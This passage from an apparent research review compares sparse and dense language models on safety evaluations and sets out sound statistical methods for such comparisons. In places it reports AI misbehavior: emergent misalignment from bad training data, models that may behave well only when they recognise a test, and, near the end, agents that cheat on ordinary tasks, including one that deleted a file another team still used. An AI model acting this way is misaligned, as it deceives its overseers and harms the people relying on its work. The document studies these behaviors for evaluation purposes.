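Minegishi and colleagues describe their evidence as mainly correlational, but they tested one practical consequence by filtering the training data of two Gemma models. For Gemma 2 2B, removing the half of a mixed dataset closest to toxic features cut misaligned answers from 87 to 57, while removing a random half left 84. Filtering with a language model as judge did almost as well, leaving 59. The experiment shows that the removed examples were harmful to train on, but it did not change the overlap between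 features, so it can't show that overlap is the cause.

Evidence that experts reduce superposition comes from toy models. In *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025) trained small networks to compress a list of independent features and then reconstruct it. In one case, a dense network compressed 20 features into six numbers. A sparse network given the same task had three experts with two numbers each and ran one expert at a time. The dense network represented ten of the features, any two of which could interfere. The sparse network represented eight, and interference was possible only between features in the same expert.

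With 100 features and the same total number of parameters, networks with more experts had less superposition. The dense network had the most superposition and the lowest reconstruction error, although the gap in error narrowed as the number of experts grew. A sparse model that avoided superposition might contain the effects of bad data better, but it might also be less capable for its total size, because superposition lets a network represent more than it otherwise could. This is another reason to match models on ability.

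The toy result does not apply directly to language models. The toy model's experts can't interfere with one another because each processes its own separate numbers. In a transformer, every expert adds its output to the same list of numbers, which later layers use as input, so features from different experts can overlap there. Minegishi and colleagues measured overlap in this shared list. Attention and any shared experts also process text on every topic, and fine-tuning can change them too.

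| Step in the argument | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Features of bad training data lie close to harmful features | Measured in four dense models and one sparse one |
| This closeness causes broad misbehavior | Correlation, plus filtering tests on two dense models |
| Separate experts reduce overlap | Toy models only |
| Large sparse models have less overlap than equally capable dense ones | Conjecture |
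| Less overlap makes sparse models resist emergent misalignment | Conjecture |

Yan and colleagues found little overlap between reasoning and safety neurons in a sparse model, but this does not fill these gaps because it may only reflect a difference in topic. Expert specialization could also hide misbehavior instead of preventing it. If bad training data changes mainly the coding experts, the model would look safe on ordinary questions but misbehave when asked to write code.

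### An experiment that would separate the hypotheses

Liang and colleagues' restoration test combined new experts with old routing, but they did not report results for old experts with new routing, which is the other half of the experiment needed. A full version would start from a sparse model with little safety training and teach it to refuse harmful requests, keeping attention fixed so that only the experts and the router could change. The researchers would then measure how often the model refuses with each combination of old or new experts and old or new routing. The hypotheses predict different refusal rates for these combinations.

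| Experts | Routing | Few experts | Routing pattern | Topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | Rarely refuses | Rarely refuses | Rarely refuses |
| New | Old | Often refuses | Rarely refuses | Often refuses |
| Old | New | Rarely refuses | Often refuses | Rarely refuses |
| New | New | Often refuses | Often refuses | Often refuses |

Intermediate results would show how much each part contributes. Every version should also answer ordinary questions, because mismatched experts and routing could garble its output.

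The table can't distinguish the few-experts hypothesis from the topic hypothesis, because doing so requires a comparison across topics. Researchers could find the new experts that matter most for refusing requests about fraud, restore only those to their old state, and test the model on fraud and malware requests. Refusals should fall for both topics if a few experts handle safety in general, but mainly for fraud if refusal arises inside the experts for each topic. As a control, researchers could instead restore other experts that run equally often on fraud requests. They should choose the experts that matter most by measuring their effect on refusals, since Marbut and colleagues found that routing frequency predicts that effect poorly.

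To test whether routing explains a difference between the architectures, researchers could give a dense model of matched capability the same training until it refuses as often as the sparse model. They could then fine-tune both models on the same harmless data until both improve equally on the new task, and see which loses more of its refusals. If the sparse model loses more, and restoring its earlier routing brings the refusals back, routing would explain the difference.

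## How should evaluations compare models of different architecture and size?

Evaluators should compare a sparse model with dense models of equal measured ability, and repeat the comparison in several model families. When both kinds are plotted on one "parameters" axis, a trend can reverse depending on whether the axis shows total or active parameters. Many published comparisons use too few model pairs or prompts to detect gaps as small as those in the best-matched pairs.

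### How a trend can change sign

Suppose researchers measure how often four invented models recognize a safety test as a test.

| Invented model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Ability score | Tests recognized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense A | 10B | 10B | 50 | 10% |
| Dense B | 30B | 30B | 55 | 12% |
| Sparse C | 100B | 5B | 70 | 18% |
| Sparse D | 300B | 15B | 75 | 20% |

A straight line fitted to these rates against the logarithm of total parameters rises by 7.3 points for every tenfold increase in size. A line fitted against the logarithm of active parameters falls by 4.6 points. Yet within each architecture, the model with more total and active parameters recognizes more tests. The second line falls only because the sparse models have higher rates and, on average, fewer active parameters. Researchers using the same four measurements could therefore reach opposite conclusions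 about whether larger models recognize more safety tests, depending on which parameter count they use.

In this example, each extra point of ability goes with 0.4 points more recognition in both kinds of model, so ability accounts for all four rates and architecture has no separate effect.

Real models can produce the same reversal. In *EmoHarbor* (2026), a test of emotional support, the sparse Qwen3-235B averaged 4.13 over ten measures and the dense Qwen3-32B averaged 2.82. The sparse model has about seven times as many total parameters, but it has 22 billion active parameters to the dense model's 32 billion. Between these two models, emotional support therefore improves as total parameters increase but worsens as active parameters increase.

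Some scaling studies of safety traits combine dense and mixture-of-experts models. One example concerns evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell a test from real use, which matters because a model that has it might behave well only during tests. In *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) trained probes on the internal activity of models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters and concluded that awareness grows predictably with size. They plotted their one mixture-of-experts model, GPT-OSS-20B, at its total size of 20 billion parameters, although only about 3.6 billion are active. Its score was substantially higher with the default chat template, the formatting that marks who is speaking, than with two alternatives. The researchers acknowledge that mixture-of-experts designs make consistent trends hard to establish.

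They also left the Qwen models out of their main analysis, partly because those models' scores did not rise with size. Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, included them in a study of 11 dense models. The probe's AUROC, which is 0.5 at chance, went from 0.711 for the smallest Qwen2.5 model to 0.792 at 3 billion parameters, 0.690 at 7 billion and 0.730 at 32 billion. In Gemma 2 it fell steadily, from 0.756 at 2 billion parameters to 0.586 at 27 billion. Size therefore predicts this trait poorly even among dense models, and neither study can show whether sparse models differ. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* fit the trend to dense models alone and then compared the sparse model with that trend at both of its sizes, which is a better method.

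### A lead that shrank after an audit

In *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior — and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a comparison of Qwen3.5 models shows how easily a formatting fault can be mistaken for an effect of architecture. The researchers tested 49 models on emotional support. In each conversation, GPT-5.5 played a person in distress for three turns. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then scored the replies twice, from 1 to 10, on nine qualities such as naming the person's feelings accurately and not rushing to give advice.

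Before scoring, the team predicted that sparse models would do worse than dense ones with similar numbers of active parameters. They compared three Qwen3.5 pairs on nine qualities, and on the raw data the sparse models won most of the 27 comparisons. The exact tally is unclear because the appendix lists 24 sparse wins, no dense wins and 4 ties, which add up to 28. If there were 4 ties, the sparse models won at most 23.

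An audit then found that the dense models often printed their reasoning in the reply, under the words "Thinking Process". The leak rate was 72 percent for the 4B model, 43 percent for the 9B and 28 percent for the 27B, but zero for the largest sparse model. The judge had probably marked the dense models down for this.

The researchers removed every scenario in which either model of a pair leaked its reasoning, and counted again.

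| Sparse model / dense model | Active parameters | Scenarios left of 30 | Sparse wins | Dense wins | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35B / 4B | 3B / 4B | 3 | – | – | – |
| 122B / 9B | 10B / 9B | 7 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| 397B / 27B | 17B / 27B | 16 | 0 | 4 | 5 |
| Total | | | 9 | 4 | 5 |

The first pair dropped out because three scenarios were too few to analyze. The result reversed in the largest pair, where the dense model was ahead on four qualities and tied on the other five. Huang and colleagues now call the whole comparison exploratory.

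Even the corrected count deserves little weight, because the bar for a win was very low. The researchers used Cliff's delta, which compares every score of one model with every score of the other:

$$\delta=P(\text{sparse scores higher})-P(\text{dense scores higher}).$$

Any delta beyond 0.05 in either direction counted as a win. With 16 scenarios per model, chance alone gives delta a standard deviation of about 0.2. By a rough calculation that ignores tied scores, two equally good models would produce a "win" for one or the other in about four out of five comparisons.

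Scores on the nine qualities are also correlated, with a single factor accounting for 71 percent of the variation, so the middle pair's nine wins amount to little more than one result, based on seven scenarios. Removing the affected data could also distort the comparison if models leak more often in some kinds of conversation than in others. Rerunning the test with a prompt that prevents the leak, as the team plans to do, would be better than discarding most of the data.

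The researchers also did not match the models on ability. In the largest pair, the dense model has about 60 percent more active parameters than the sparse one, but the sparse one has almost 15 times as many parameters in total. The reversal is therefore weak evidence that dense models give better support.

Problems with hidden reasoning occur in sparse models as well as dense ones. In *When Should LLMs Reason?* (2026), the sparse Qwen3.5-35B-A3B wrote an average of 1,895 tokens per answer with its thinking channel suppressed, more than the 1,703 when told to reason step by step. Evaluators should read a sample of each model's raw output before trusting a setting labeled "no reasoning".

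### Fitting behavior to ability

A sounder design puts ability on the horizontal axis and asks whether sparse models fall off the line that dense models follow. Evaluators first choose ability tests that bear on the behavior. They measure ability and behavior in as many dense models as they can, fit a line, and compare each sparse model's rate with the value the line gives at its ability. With several families, one equation can cover all the models:

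$$\ln\frac{y_i}{1-y_i}=a_f+b\,C_i+g\,S_i.$$

Here *y<sub>i</sub>* is the rate of the behavior in model *i*, *C<sub>i</sub>* is the model's ability, and *S<sub>i</sub>* is 1 for a sparse model and 0 for a dense one. Each family has its own baseline *a<sub>f</sub>*, which accounts for differences between developers. The logarithm keeps predicted rates between 0 and 100 percent. The number of interest is *g*, the effect of being sparse at equal ability. If *g* were 0.3, a rate of 10 percent in a dense model would correspond to about 13 percent in an equally able sparse one.

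A team with only one model family can estimate the effect of architecture by interpolating between two dense models. On the Qwen developers' ability tests, for example, Qwen3-30B-A3B scores about a fifth of the way from the 14B dense model to the 32B one. If the 14B model complied with 10 percent of harmful requests and the 32B model with 6 percent, interpolation would predict about 9.2 percent for an equally able dense model. The difference between the sparse model's rate and 9.2 percent is the estimate. The Qwen ability scores come from the models before post-training, so a team should measure ability again in the versions it tests for safety.

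One sparse model is rarely enough, because dense models do not lie exactly on a line either. Suppose a family has five dense models with ability scores of 40, 50, 60, 70 and 80, and their rates scatter around the line by 3 points. For a sparse model with an ability of 65, the 95 percent prediction interval is

$$\pm\,3.18\times 3\times\sqrt{1+\frac{1}{5}+\frac{(65-60)^2}{1000}}\approx\pm\,10.6\text{ points}.$$

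The factor 3.18 allows for having only five models, and 1,000 is the sum of their abilities' squared distances from the average. A gap of 8 points would be unremarkable. Fifteen dense models over the same range would narrow the interval only to about 6.7 points, because individual models would still scatter. Averaging over several sparse models reduces that scatter. The interval also widens outside the dense models' ability range, which is a problem for the largest sparse models because no dense model in their family is as capable.

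Evaluations should compare models from the same generation as well as the same developer. Across 15 Qwen models, Huang and colleagues found that emotional-support scores correlated more strongly with model generation (0.80) than with parameter count (0.57). When they checked a second family, GLM, the sparse GLM-4.5-Air scored higher than the dense GLM-4-32B on five of eight qualities and tied on three, but it was also the newer model. The "dense vs. MoE" comparison in *When Should LLMs Reason?* has a wider generation gap, from Qwen2.5-32B to Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, so newer training could account for the sparse model's entire 4.8-point lead in accuracy.

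Evaluations should still report both total and active parameter counts. If sparse models do deviate from the line, other researchers can check whether the gap grows with total size, active size or sparsity. In Huang and colleagues' data, emotional-support scores correlated at 0.83 with total parameters and 0.77 with active parameters, a difference too small to favor either count.

### How many pairs and how many prompts

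A single pair of models can't establish a general effect of architecture. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025) found that the sparse Qwen3-30B-A3B was better calibrated than the dense Qwen3-32B when confidence was judged by the wording of their answers. The dense model is the more capable of the two, so greater ability does not explain the sparse model's advantage. But the paper warns that few comparable pairs exist, and the two models may have learned to express doubt differently in post-training.

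The sign test shows how many pairs a general claim needs. If architecture made no difference, each pair would be equally likely to favor either kind. The chance that four pairs would all point the same way, in either direction, is

$$p=2\times\left(\tfrac12\right)^4=0.125.$$

If four pairs of models all differ in the same direction, a two-sided sign test gives p = 0.125, well above the usual threshold of 0.05. This applies to the four pairs that Yan and colleagues trained on mathematics and on a copying task, where the difference was smaller for the sparse model every time. Six unanimous pairs would give 0.031. If one pair disagreed, the test would need nine pairs in total to get below 0.05. Testing the same four pairs on three kinds of prompt produces 12 comparisons, but still only four independent pairs.

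The number of prompts determines how small a gap a study can detect between two particular models. To have 80 percent power, meaning a four-in-five chance of detecting a real gap at the 0.05 threshold, each model needs about

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

prompts, where *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub> are the two true rates. Telling 15 percent from 10 percent takes 7.84 × 0.2175 / 0.0025, or about 680 prompts per model. The table gives the smallest higher rate that a study could reliably tell from 10 percent.

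| Prompts per model | Detectable rate |
|---|---|
| 50 | 32% |
| 300 | 18% |
| 680 | 15% |
| 3,800 | 12% |
| 14,700 | 11% |

Fang's second set of adversarial prompts started from 50 requests, and HEx-PHI has 300. Both are too small to reliably detect the gaps of about one point between models in the best-matched pairs. Of the three evaluations, only the K2-Horizon evaluation, with 16,458 prompts, is large enough to do so.

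Giving both models the same prompts and comparing their responses to each one can reduce the number of prompts needed. Suppose only the sparse model complies on 9 percent of prompts, only the dense model on 4 percent, and both on 6 percent. The compliance rates are again 15 and 10 percent, but about 400 prompts are now enough, because pairing removes the noise that comes from some prompts being harder than others for both models to refuse.

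Adding prompts can't make up for testing too few models. Testing two models on ten thousand prompts would measure the gap between them very precisely, but it wouldn't show whether another pair would have the same gap.

### What to report

The *Qwen3 Technical Report* usefully lists architecture and active parameters above the scores in its comparison tables. A safety comparison needs to list these too, along with several settings that can change a result as much as architecture might.

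| Report | Reason |
|---|---|
| Total and active parameters | A trend can reverse between the two |
| Experts per layer and experts run per token | Running fewer experts than usual weakened refusal in some models |
| Precision | Researchers often quantize the sparse model and not the dense one |
| Serving engine, its version and batch size | Different software can give different answers to the same prompt |
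| Chat template, system prompt and reasoning setting | Each can change the behavior under study |
| Ability scores for the exact versions tested | Readers need them to check the match |
| Judge model, its instructions and its threshold | Judges differ in what they count as harmful |
| Random seeds and number of repeats | Readers need them to separate a real gap from run-to-run variation |
| Discarded answers, by model | Removing them can reverse a result |

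In Huang and colleagues' data, scores varied by about 0.1 points when the same judge scored a conversation again, but by about 1.4 points between judges. Repeating one judge therefore makes a result look far more certain than it is. Judges may also favor their own developer's models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 improved on its predecessor at holding back advice by 1.42 points in its own scoring, 1.00 in GPT-5.4's and 0.38 in GLM-5's. A comparison of sparse and dense models should include at least one judge from a developer whose models are not in the test.

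Evaluators should also report each behavior separately. Between GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, the score for holding back advice fell by 2.44 points, while the average over all nine qualities fell by only 0.32.

### Closed models and the spread between releases

Evaluators can't match most closed models by size, but they can measure a closed model's capability and compare its behavior with the trend for dense models at that capability. A large deviation from that trend is a useful warning even when its cause is unknown.

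Differences in behavior between models will often have causes other than architecture. When Huang and colleagues told GPT-5 to listen and give advice only when asked, its score for holding back advice rose by 3.46 points, passing GPT-4.1's usual score. Two other judges measured a smaller rise of 1.5 to 1.7 points. An instruction doesn't change a model's architecture, so GPT-5's low score without it probably reflected how OpenAI had trained the model to respond by default.

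In December 2026, the security startup Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that shows how much current releases differ. One of its benchmarks measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. For each of 20 models, it averages the share of runs with cheating over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one scenario in which an agent asked to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using.

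The table compares some of these gaps with those in the two best-matched pairs of sparse and dense models. The tests measure different behaviors, so only the rough sizes of the gaps are comparable.

| Models | Behavior | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B (dense) and 35B-A3B (sparse) | Complying with harmful requests | 0.8 |
| K2-Horizon 32B (dense) and 36B (sparse) | Average safety score, out of 100 | 1.0 |
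| GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol | Cheating | 0.3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Opus 5 | Cheating | 10.0 |
| Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Cheating | 10.6 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash | Cheating | 62.0 |

Gray Swan published reports on two Gemini 4 models six days apart, and those models differ by about ten times as much as either matched pair. Architecture could explain some of the differences between closed models. The cheating test is also too imprecise to detect a gap of one point. Faisal reports a rate of 4.1 percent for Claude Opus 5.5, with a confidence interval from 1.2 to 7.8 percent.

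The tracker's results could easily be mistaken for evidence that sparse models cheat more. The four open-weight models cheated in 16.6 to 44.1 percent of runs, and InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) lists open models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot among the worst performers. Most leading open-weight models are sparse, but the closed models that rarely cheat may be sparse too. The two highest cheating rates, 50.9 percent for Grok 4.7 and 62.8 percent for Gemini 3.8 Flash, came from closed models.
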